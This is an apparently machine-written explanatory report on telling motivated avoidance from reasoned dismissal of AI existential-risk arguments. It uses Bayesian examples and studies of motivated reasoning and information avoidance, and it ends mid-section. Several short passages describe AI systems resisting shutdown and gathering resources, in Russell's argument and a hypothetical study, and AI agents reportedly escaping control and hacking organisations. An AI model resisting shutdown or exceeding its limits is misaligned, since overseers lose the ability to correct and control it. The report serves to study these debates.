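# Telling Motivated Avoidance from Reasoned Dismissal of AI Risk Arguments

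## What is the difference between avoiding an argument and dismissing it?

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In this report, "the concerned" are people who think the risk is substantial, and "skeptics" are people who think it is very small or not worth acting on. Neither term implies good or bad reasoning.

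The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gives a standard version of the argument for concern. Designers build a machine to pursue an objective, but they cannot specify that objective completely and correctly. It will leave out things that people value, and a machine far more capable than people could do great harm in pursuing it. Switching the machine off may not work, because it cannot reach any objective while it is off, so a capable enough machine will take steps to stay on. It will gather resources for the same reason. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that most goals give an agent reasons to survive and gain resources, even if nobody built those aims in.

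Many skeptics say that they have weighed this argument and found it weak. Some people concerned about AI risk suspect that these skeptics never weighed it, and turned away because its conclusion is frightening, expensive, or insulting to their profession. In support, they point to skeptics who refuse to engage, examine unwelcome evidence more severely than welcome evidence, keep changing their objections, get angry, or fail to update (change a probability in response to new evidence). To judge whether these signs can distinguish the two kinds of skeptic, we first need to define the two kinds.

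### A long-standing charge

Alan Turing made an early form of the accusation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering objections to the idea that machines could think. He called one of them the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which held that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affected most of those who thought about the subject at all. He expected it to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. Turing was writing about thinking machines, not extinction, and he gave no evidence for his claims about people's motives.

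Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), from which he adapted his article, has a longer list of what he calls "various forms of denial". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no worry. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. Russell mostly answers these arguments without discussing the motives behind them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, approvingly quotes Russell's overall verdict that reasonable objections might exist, but that he had "yet to see such an objection". Russell does suggest a motive when he discusses a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, which said without argument that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He suspected "tribalism", the instinct of a group to close ranks against a perceived attack.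 He may be right, but an unsupported sentence in a committee's report can have more ordinary explanations, and people argue badly about many subjects in which they have no stake.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared skepticism about AI risk with the denial of climate change. He calls skeptics smart and ethical, and he keeps the term "AI Risk Deniers" for people who reject any concern, even about systems already in use. He accepts the word "skeptic" for those who doubt the risks of future superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker. Still, he thinks that a researcher whose career, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe. He also reports a suggestion, close to Turing's, that machines able to outperform people threaten people's sense of self-worth. However, he defines denial as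 unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", which treats the disputed point as settled and so would count a great many people as deniers. The consensus he has in mind is largely that of AI safety researchers, and in Field's later survey of 111 AI specialists, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

In September 2026, Futrelle (2026) complained in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, that a surprisingly large number of progressive critics were "reflexively dismissing" reports of AI danger as marketing. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped control and hacked other organisations, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, likewise compares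 "AI denial" on the left with climate denial on the right, and Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies the label to people who doubt AI's historical importance in general. Lennard (2026) makes the opposite charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on the same day as Futrelle's article, which ties talk of apocalypse to the enrichment of tech executives. Futrelle's case depends on the dismissal being reflexive. A critic who dismisses a company's warning as advertising may have stopped thinking, or may have reached that conclusion after watching the industry exaggerate for years.

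### Wanting a conclusion and not wanting to know

Researchers on motivated reasoning still build on psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People seeking accuracy choose those they consider most appropriate, while people seeking a certain conclusion choose those most likely to produce it. In ordinary use, and in the rest of this report, motivated reasoning means the directional kind, in which the wish to reach a conclusion shapes the reasoning along with the evidence.

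Kunda also argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. A student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She will feel objective because she does not notice that her hopes influenced what she recalled, or that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion. But if the evidence that she will do badly is strong enough, she will have to accept it.

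People can defend a wide range of views on AI existential risk, because nobody can test the whole argument by waiting for the outcome, and the intermediate steps involve forecasts about machines that do not exist yet. A motivated skeptic will therefore usually have reasons to offer and will usually believe them, so giving reasons does not rule out a motive.

Kunda's account covers what people do with an argument they have encountered, but people can also avoid encountering it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on this behavior and sets two conditions for "active avoidance". The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be willing to avoid it even if access were free. The second condition is needed because a person who skips an expensive medical test may dislike the price or the news, or may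 use the price as an excuse for avoiding the news.

In one experiment in their review, researchers offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. To avoid learning their result, 16% gave up a $10 payment for the virus that most of them regarded as more serious, and 5% did so for the milder one. They can't have been trying to save money, since refusing the result lost them $10. By contrast, in a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result, but only 23% of these said they had stayed away out of fear. Some of the others may have been hiding their fear, perhaps from themselves, but a clinic that attributed every missed appointment to fear would probably have been wrong about many of its patients.

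Motivated avoidance of an AI risk argument means either rejecting the argument or staying away from it because accepting it would be unpleasant, against one's interests or threatening to one's identity. It need not be foolish. Golman and colleagues point out that someone at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily without the test result, and a person with no influence over AI could make a similar case for not dwelling on extinction.

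### Reasons that bear on the question

Reasoned dismissal is rejecting an argument, or declining to study it further, for reasons that bear on its truth or on the value of more study. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is reasoning towards an end "extrinsic to truth, consistency, and other epistemic goals", a definition from the philosopher Jon Ellis that Yim adopts in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*.

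LeCun's public position has the form of a reasoned dismissal. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In part of their reconstruction, LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will filter out the attacks. He also argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Any of these claims could be false, but all of them bear on whether the danger is real. Among the podcast's guests generally, optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom over present facts, which leaves plenty of room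 for honest disagreement.

Whether a dismissal is reasoned or motivated does not determine whether it is correct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates three common counterarguments entirely on their merits and treats the people who put them forward as "of little or no relevance". This seems the right way to find out whether AI is dangerous. Motives matter for narrower purposes, such as deciding how much weight to give a skeptic's opinion when it comes without an argument, or whether more evidence would change the skeptic's mind.

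### Ignorance, lack of time and insincerity

A person who has never encountered the argument can neither avoid it nor dismiss it. This group may be large even among specialists. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the term. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field interprets this as a gap in education, which is plausible, but only about a tenth of the people approached replied, and the correlation has other possible explanations. People who find the subject alarming may read more about it, and people who dislike it will stay ignorant of its vocabulary. Yampolskiy lists both ignorance of the literature and conflict of interest as causes of skepticism, but they call for different remedies, since a reading list may help people who don't know the literature but will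 do less for people who don't want to read it.

Other people know that the argument exists but have better uses for their time. Golman and colleagues explicitly exclude them from active avoidance, because reading takes time and attention even when the book is free. These people are not necessarily dismissing the argument either. A hospital doctor who has not opened a book on AI may have no view about whether the argument is sound. She is dismissing it if she says that she looked at a summary, thought it hopeless and saw no point in going on, but not if she says only that she is on call until Thursday.

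People also say things in public that they do not believe. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". An executive who denies a risk he believes in is being dishonest, and Kunda's account of how people reason their way to comfortable beliefs is not needed to explain his denial. Outsiders can judge only by what people say, and Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express in interviews need not match the private reasoning that produced their opinions.

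### A matter of degree

The same person will often be both an avoider and a reasoned dismisser. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat accuracy goals (wanting to be right) and directional goals (wanting to reach a certain answer) as separate quantities, so a person can hold both strongly at once. They find this more convincing than a single scale on which more of one means less of the other, because people hold conflicting goals all the time. Most researchers speak of motivated reasoning only where the directional goal dominates. Directional goals also tend to be stronger for beliefs that are closer to a person's identity.

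An engineer who has spent twenty years building AI systems and owns shares in her company might have both motives and reasons for dismissing the argument for existential risk. She would hate to be wrong, but she also knows the technology well and has a relevant argument: she thinks machines will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. The difference depends on how far her conclusion would move if she no longer wanted it to be true and the evidence stayed the same. If it would hardly move, her dismissal is mostly reasoned, however convenient she finds it.

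### How much a sign is worth

Nobody can run that experiment on the engineer, so people fall back on signs. A sign works like a medical test, and its worth depends on how often it turns up in people who have the condition compared with people who do not. The likelihood ratio expresses this: how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule then says how far to move from the prior, the probability one gave to the hypothesis before seeing the sign:

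odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of avoiders and 40% of reasoned dismissers decline an invitation to debate AI risk. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. If an observer initially thinks a skeptic is equally likely to be an avoider or a reasoned dismisser, a refusal moves the odds of avoidance from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. An observer who started at 20% should move only to about 27%. Moving from 50% to 90% on one sign would take a ratio of 9, for example if 90% of avoiders and only 10% of dismissers declined. If the skeptic accepts the invitation, a suspicion of 50% should fall to 40%. An observer who would not lower the suspicion after an acceptance should not raise it after a refusal.

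The calculation assumes that everyone is either an avoider or a reasoned dismisser, and the busy doctor is neither. If the example has 100 avoiders, 100 dismissers and 100 people with no time, 90% of whom decline, there are 190 refusals, and 60 of them, just under 32%, come from avoiders. Avoiders made up 33% of the group before anyone answered the invitation, so a refusal is now slight evidence against avoidance rather than for it.

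Several signs together can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Two independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to 2.25 and raise a 50% suspicion to 69%. If the skeptic turned down the debate and also left a book on AI risk unread, a busy schedule might explain both, and the second sign would then add little to the first.

A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 can't distinguish avoidance from dismissal, because both explanations predict it equally well. This problem is called observational equivalence, and it is a real concern here. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that every experiment said to demonstrate motivated reasoning had this problem. The subjects might have reached flattering conclusions because they wanted to, or because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed.

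## Can the way people respond to evidence reveal a motive?

One way to look for a motive is to give people evidence they will not like and watch how they respond. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) did this with capital punishment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, which psychologists still cite as classic evidence that people judge new facts by what they already think.

They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half in favor of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it does not. For each study, the student first read a card with only the result and reported any change of opinion. The student then read about the method, the criticisms and the researchers' replies, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was,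 and again reported any change of opinion. All the scales ran from −8 to +8.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) gives the averages. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the opposing study at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were looked similar. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it, although everyone had read the same two studies.

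At first, when the students had seen only a study's result, both groups moved toward it. Opponents did not turn against the study that found deterrence until they had read about its method and its critics. This fits Kunda's view that people need material for a justification before they can believe what they want.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, but they think the original design could not show that evidence polarises people, because every student read the same mixture and the study had no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read on each side, the opinions of supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. The polarisation also depends on asking people how far their opinion has moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found it.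 *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, called genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

The gap in the ratings has held up much better. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students read arguments on subjects such as animal testing and school uniforms. The students rated arguments for their own side as better, but on average their opinions still moved towards whichever arguments they had read. So people do think less of evidence that contradicts their views, but it is harder to tell whether they do so because they dislike its conclusion.

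### Distrust without a motive

Most readers will doubt a newspaper report that a local man has run a mile in two minutes, even if they have no stake in how fast people run. Lord and colleagues accepted this point about their own students. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) quotes them as writing that there could be "no real quarrel" with thinking better of studies that fit one's expectations, and that people are right to be skeptical of reports of miraculous virgin births.

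A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Two people each think there is a 50% chance that a source warns about AI only if the danger is real, and a 50% chance that it warns whatever the facts are. One puts the chance that the danger is real at 20%, and the other puts it at 80%. Then the source issues a warning.

The first person, the skeptic, thought a warning had a 60% chance of coming, with 50 points from the possibility that the source always warns and 10 from the possibility that it is reliable and the danger is real. Only 10 of the 60 points involve a reliable source, so the warning lowers the skeptic's trust in the source from 50% to 17%. For the second person, who was already concerned, 40 of 90 points involve a reliable source, so trust falls only to 44%. Both become more worried, with the skeptic's estimate of the danger rising from 20% to 33% and the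 concerned person's from 80% to 89%. Neither wanted to reach a particular conclusion, yet an onlooker would see a skeptic who dismissed the source and a concerned person who barely lowered their trust in it, much as in the death penalty experiment.

### Three people hear the same warning

These two people agreed about the source before hearing from it. In the dispute over AI, people often disagree about the source too. Suppose three people each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hear the head of an AI company warn of human extinction.

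The first thinks executives do not frighten customers and regulators without good cause. The second thinks talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, so the executive would say it whether or not it was true. The third thinks a company facing a real catastrophe would tend to keep quiet, so a public warning is slightly more likely if the danger is unreal.

| Listener | Chance of the warning if the risk is real | Chance of the warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning | Belief if no warning comes |
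|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Second | the same | the same | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 14% | 27% |

For the first listener, odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 4 become 1 to 1, or 50%. For the third, they become 1 to 6, or about 14%. All three listeners follow Bayes' rule, although the first becomes much more worried, the second doesn't change their estimate, and the third becomes less worried. Someone who shares the first listener's opinion of executives may find the second closed-minded and the third perverse, but none of the three calculations depends on what the listener wants to be true.

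Bayes' rule does limit how the listeners can respond. The last column shows what each of them must believe if the executive stays silent. The third listener, who found the warning reassuring, has to find silence worrying. Finding silence reassuring as well would violate Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no set of starting beliefs can make rational.

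For the same reason, a person who follows the rule cannot expect to end up more confident. The possible rises and falls in confidence, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real political opinions often break this condition, because people can predict which way their views will drift. But Dorst does not think that polarisation is largely irrational, and suggests that the standard models of rationality need revising. Even a clear breach would be evidence of a mistake in reasoning, which doesn't establish a motive, because people also make mistakes about roulette wheels when they don't care which color wins.

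### How the same facts can drive people apart

The first and third listeners moved in opposite directions because they disagreed about how executives behave. Jern and colleagues studied a stricter case, in which two people agree on how every fact bears on every other fact and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, they must move in the same direction. If it also depends on something else about which they hold different beliefs, they can rationally move apart.

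Their simplest illustration of the role of background assumptions is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

They then built a similar explanation for the death penalty experiment. Alice gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but she thinks most experts disagree with her. Bob gives it 20%, and he also thinks most experts disagree with him. Both assume that studies are 90% accurate if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies no more accurate than a coin toss. Each then reads one study that finds deterrence and one that doesn't. Such a split is more likely if studies are coin tosses than if they are 90%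 accurate, so it suggests that the experts are wrong. Since Alice and Bob each believed the experts disagreed with them, both become more confident. Alice moves from 80% to about 88%, and Bob from 20% to about 12%.

This answers the complaint Lord and colleagues made about their students, which was that they marked down the unwelcome study and then used the marked-down evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified marking it down. Lord and colleagues did not object to the marking down itself. Alice also strengthens her belief this way, and she is right to. She would be wrong only if she dismissed the unwelcome study completely instead of keeping some probability that it was right.

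Nobody knows whether the Stanford students reasoned like Alice and Bob, and Jern and colleagues say only that the experiment cannot rule it out. But it is easy to imagine people in the AI dispute making the same kind of assumptions. A skeptic may believe that alarmed researchers have talked each other into a false consensus, while a concerned person may believe the same of complacent engineers. If both read one reassuring study and one alarming study, each could reasonably become more confident in their original view.

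Accidents can have a similar effect. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became surer of their original views about whether nuclear power was safe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger. People who read about an AI agent that escaped its limits and was then shut down could split in the same way.

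To test whether people ever reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a puzzle about a patient with one of four imaginary diseases. Participants formed their starting beliefs from charts of earlier cases, then saw conflicting results from two medical tests. Some also had to say which test they thought was accurate. Among these, 43% became more confident when that was the mathematically correct response, compared with 22% in a control group. But many people got the puzzle wrong, and without the extra question, the most common response in the group that should have become more confident was to become less confident. The experiment shows that some people can become more confident through reasoning alone, on a subject in which they have no stake, but it can't show how often this happens with subjects they care about.

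### The evidence from climate change

Yampolskiy and Bregman both compare the dismissal of AI risk to climate change denial, so it matters whether researchers have found a motive behind that denial. Druckman and McGrath (2018) reviewed the studies in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* and concluded that researchers had not. Most of the findings fit a model in which people are protecting a belief, but they fit equally well with one in which people want the truth and disagree about whom to trust.

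Druckman and McGrath imagine a climate skeptic who rejects a scientific report on warming but accepts a news article about a "climate hoax". The skeptic might be protecting an existing opinion, or might generally distrust scientists and trust that news outlet. Both explanations fit the same beliefs before and after reading, so knowing those beliefs does not help to tell which is right.

The actual studies run into the same difficulty. In one, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans that people cause climate change, but it did not persuade knowledgeable Republicans. They may have been defending their position, or they may already have had little trust in climate scientists. In another, Republicans read one of eight messages in favor of government action on the climate. None increased their support and three reduced it. Even a drop in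 support need not involve a motive, because a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests can sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker recommends.

Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning about the climate is common or rare. They also say that researchers too easily treat their own view of a source as the standard and then look for a motive in anyone who rejects it. The distinction matters in practice because someone who wants the truth may respond to better evidence, or to the same evidence from a person they trust, while someone who is protecting a belief may first need a reason to stop protecting it.

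Motivated and unmotivated people may be even harder to tell apart than Druckman and McGrath suggest. On their account, people who seek accuracy judge a piece of evidence independently of the belief it bears on, though their other beliefs, such as their trust in scientists, may affect the judgment. But in the earlier calculation, the skeptic's trust in the source fell from 50% to 17% because of a prior belief about AI risk, even though the skeptic had no wish to protect that belief.

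### Why changing the conclusion does not isolate the wish

Experimenters have tried to get around this by keeping the evidence the same and changing only who would welcome it. Some describe the same research method to everyone but switch the result. Others attribute the same statement to a friendly or an unfriendly political party. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that both designs often fail, because the switch changes not only the motive but also other things that affect reasoning.

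*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, discusses a well-known experiment by Dan Kahan. He gave Americans a short reasoning test and told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, which implied that they were more open-minded. He told others that climate skeptics score higher. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change did better, and people on the right when told that skeptics did. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could people's earlier experience. Someone who has spent years among sensible people on one side, and has mostly heard foolish arguments from the other, will also find the result that favors their side more believable. When Kahan switched the result, he changed both how welcome it was and how well it fitted what people already believed.

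An AI version would have the same flaw. Suppose an experimenter shows the engineer from the previous section a study in which an AI system resists being shut down, and shows an equally skeptical colleague the same study with the opposite result. If the engineer finds more faults than her colleague does, she may be protecting her career. But she may also have shut down many systems without trouble, which would give her reason to doubt the study.

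Tappin and colleagues also point out that people who rate evidence harshly may still be persuaded by it. They cite an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research that linked heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. These women rated the research more harshly than men and light drinkers did, but they also raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Tappin and colleagues therefore measured what people believed before and after a signal of known accuracy, which is one of several designs that can test for a motive better than watching people argue.

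None of this shows that people are free of motives, because a Bayesian model with enough freedom in its starting assumptions can fit almost any pattern of responses. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) therefore calls much of the classic evidence "symmetrically undiagnostic", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the view that people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires. A skeptic who can describe beliefs that would justify ignoring a warning has shown only that an innocent explanation is possible.

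### When the distrust itself has a motive

The innocent explanations above all start from what people believe about a source, or about experts in general, without explaining where those beliefs came from. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2019) built a formal model in which wishes can shape them. In his example, a newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office, and a reader likes the politician but has no feelings about the newspaper. If the report is true, the reader has no reason to think the newspaper is biased, and if the newspaper is biased, the report may be false. The reader can therefore keep admiring the politician, and hold a coherent view of the world, by deciding that the newspaper is biased.

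Little calls a belief "core" if the person wants a particular answer and "auxiliary" if the person does not mind what the answer is. People want all their beliefs to be plausible, but their wishes apply directly only to the core ones. In the model, a person settles on the set of conclusions θ that gives the highest value of

log f(θ | s) + v(θ)

Here s is the new information, f(θ | s) is the probability or density that Bayes' rule gives to the conclusions θ after s arrives, and v(θ) is how much the person likes those conclusions. Because the first term is a logarithm, adding to v(θ) has the same effect as multiplying the plausibility of a conclusion.

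Suppose the engineer hears the executive's warning. She wants there to be no danger so much that she triples the weight of any conclusion that there is none. She does not care whether the executive is sincere. The plausibility figures in the table are invented.

| Conclusion | Plausibility after the warning | Weight with the wish |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and the executive is sincere | 60% | 60 |
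| The danger is real and the executive exaggerates by habit | 10% | 10 |
| There is no danger and the executive is sincere but mistaken | 5% | 15 |
| There is no danger and the executive exaggerates by habit | 25% | 75 |

The wish leads her to choose the last row instead of the first, so she now believes that the executive exaggerates, although she never wished to think so. As in Kunda's account, the wish has limits. If stronger evidence moved ten points from the last row to the first, the weights would be 70 and 45, and she would accept that the danger is real.

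This weakens a common defence. The engineer can sincerely say that she isn't avoiding anything and simply doesn't trust the executive. If someone asked how far she trusts executives and then checked her reasoning with Bayes' rule, they would find no error, because her wish has already lowered her trust. But the second listener, who was unmoved by the same warning, says the same thing, and may have learned to distrust executives by watching them exaggerate for years. Distrust of a source can explain why someone ignores a warning, but it doesn't show whether they had a motive.

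Little presents the model as a way to unite many findings from psychology, and does not argue that it explains any particular result better than rival models. The model shows that motivated distrust is possible and coherent, but doesn't establish that it is common. An election study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager shows how much an auxiliary belief can affect the way people interpret evidence. According to Neuroscience News' *The Key to Debunking False Beliefs Is by Addressing Underlying Belief Systems*, about a third of their participants attributed a hypothetical election loss almost entirely to fraud. Once people find fraud plausible, they have less reason to treat a loss as evidence of how the public voted. Some participants may have come to believe in fraud because they wanted their candidate to win, and others because they had heard about it from people they trusted.

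When the distrust began and how far it extends can help explain it. If the engineer doubted AI executives long before they mentioned extinction, and also doubts them when they promise that their products are safe, her wish about this one warning is a poor explanation. If her distrust appeared along with the warning and covers nothing else, Little's account becomes more plausible. But trusting some statements more than others can also be reasonable, since a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. The first two listeners disagree about whether a warning of extinction harms an AI company or helps to sell its products.

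## Does refusing to engage with the arguments show avoidance?

The engineer who distrusts AI executives has heard their warning. Other skeptics haven't, because they turn down debates, leave the books unread and ignore the emails. People worried about AI often treat this refusal as the clearest sign of avoidance. The herpes experiment showed that some people will give up money to avoid bad news, and economists have measured similar behavior in everyday life, where the information was cheap and useful.

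### Patients and investors who would rather not know

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and since 1993 people at risk have been able to find out for certain with a blood test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. Over ten years about 7% took it, including about 5% who did so before anyone had seen symptoms. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, although consultations could double the cost. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, work and retirement.

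Worries about privacy could explain some of the low testing rate, so the rate does not prove that people were afraid of the answer. Many of those who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. The beliefs of untested people are better evidence of avoidance. Investigators regularly examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the findings. Among untested people whose symptoms made the investigator at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average person put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52%, and 11% saw no chance at all. Untested people also mostly made the same choices about money, leisure and retirement as people who were certain they did not have the gene.

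Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which hope has a value of its own. For someone who will live as if healthy unless a test proves otherwise, the value of taking the test is

p(Ω − δ) − C

Here p is the chance that a person has the gene, Ω is the harm from making the wrong plans if they have it, δ is the weight they give to looking forward to a healthy future, and C is the cost of the test. If δ is larger than Ω, the person will refuse even a free test. If Ω is larger, the test becomes more attractive as p rises, which fits the finding that people were more likely to take it after their symptoms got worse. In this model, a person who refuses the test is not making a mistake.

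The same reasoning can apply to AI. A retired teacher who has no influence over AI loses little by making the wrong plans, so even a mild preference for hope could justify leaving the subject alone. A government minister could do far more harm by planning badly, but most of that harm would fall on other people, and a minister who thinks only of personal comfort may ignore it.

Investors can check their accounts in seconds for free. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, compared daily logins at the American investment company Vanguard with recent share prices. Vanguard averaged about 417,000 logins a day, and a rise of one percentage point in recent returns went with 18,000 to 23,000 more. Among Swedish pension savers, the increase was smaller, at just over 1%.

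Investors might log in more when markets rise because newspapers cover rising markets more, or because they want to buy. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, found better evidence of motivated avoidance in 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts. Logins fell by 9.5% after a day on which the market declined. But investors who held only bonds logged in more when shares were down, although they were exposed to the same news. The pattern sometimes reversed after very large falls, apparently because investors wanted to know their losses more than they wanted to avoid looking.

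These studies can point to a motive because looking takes the same effort every day, while the news an investor expects changes. We usually have no such comparison when a skeptic refuses to read a book about AI risk. It would help to know whether the same person reads reassuring books about AI of similar length and difficulty. Someone who refuses both kinds may just not want to read about AI.

### Can someone who knows the answer ignore the evidence?

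In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to justify ignoring all contrary evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the steps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example in which a woman knows that her car is in the parking lot. She also knows that if it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading. So she knows that any such evidence would mislead her. She doesn't want to be misled, so she should decide now to ignore it, even if a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like hers towed away. The conclusion seems absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong.

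The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the colleague has spoken, the woman may no longer know where her car is, so she can no longer assume that the report is misleading. Kripke answered that he was talking about a decision made in advance. If she refuses to let the colleague speak, she never receives the evidence that would have undermined her knowledge. A skeptic who won't open the book is closer to this second case.

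*On synchronic dogmatism* (Borges, 2015) argues that to justify such a decision, a person must not only know something but also know that they know it. In Borges's example, his bicycle is chained up in his backyard, and it would be ridiculous for him to decide in advance to ignore a neighbor who sees no bicycle there, or the police when they call to say they have found it on the edge of town. But Kripke himself accepted that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational, and few people would criticize an engineer for throwing away plans for a perpetual motion machine unread.

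The argument gives little help to most AI risk skeptics, because it applies only to someone who already knows the answer. Someone who puts the risk at 1% doesn't claim to know that it is zero, so they can't assume that every argument for it is misleading. But they can still say that reading more isn't worth the effort. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence maximizes expected value when the effort required is negligible. When the effort is significant, whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the evidence could change what the person does.

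As an example with invented numbers, suppose a minister can spend 10 units on a precaution that would prevent a loss of 100 units if a danger is real. An adviser offers the minister a paper arguing that it is real. The minister thinks the paper has an 80% chance of holding up under careful study if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it is not.

| Minister's first estimate of the danger | Estimate if the paper survives study | Takes the precaution then? | Expected loss without reading | Expected loss after reading |
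|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | Yes | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4% | No | 1 | 1 |

If the minister's first estimate is 5%, the minister should read the paper unless doing so costs more than 1.7 units. If it is 1%, the precaution would not be worth its cost even if the paper had no visible flaw, so the minister loses nothing by skipping it. An observer would see the same refusal in both cases. Wishful thinking could have produced the low first estimate, as in Little's model of distorted beliefs, but refusing to read the paper does not show that it did.

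### Ignoring an argument one cannot answer

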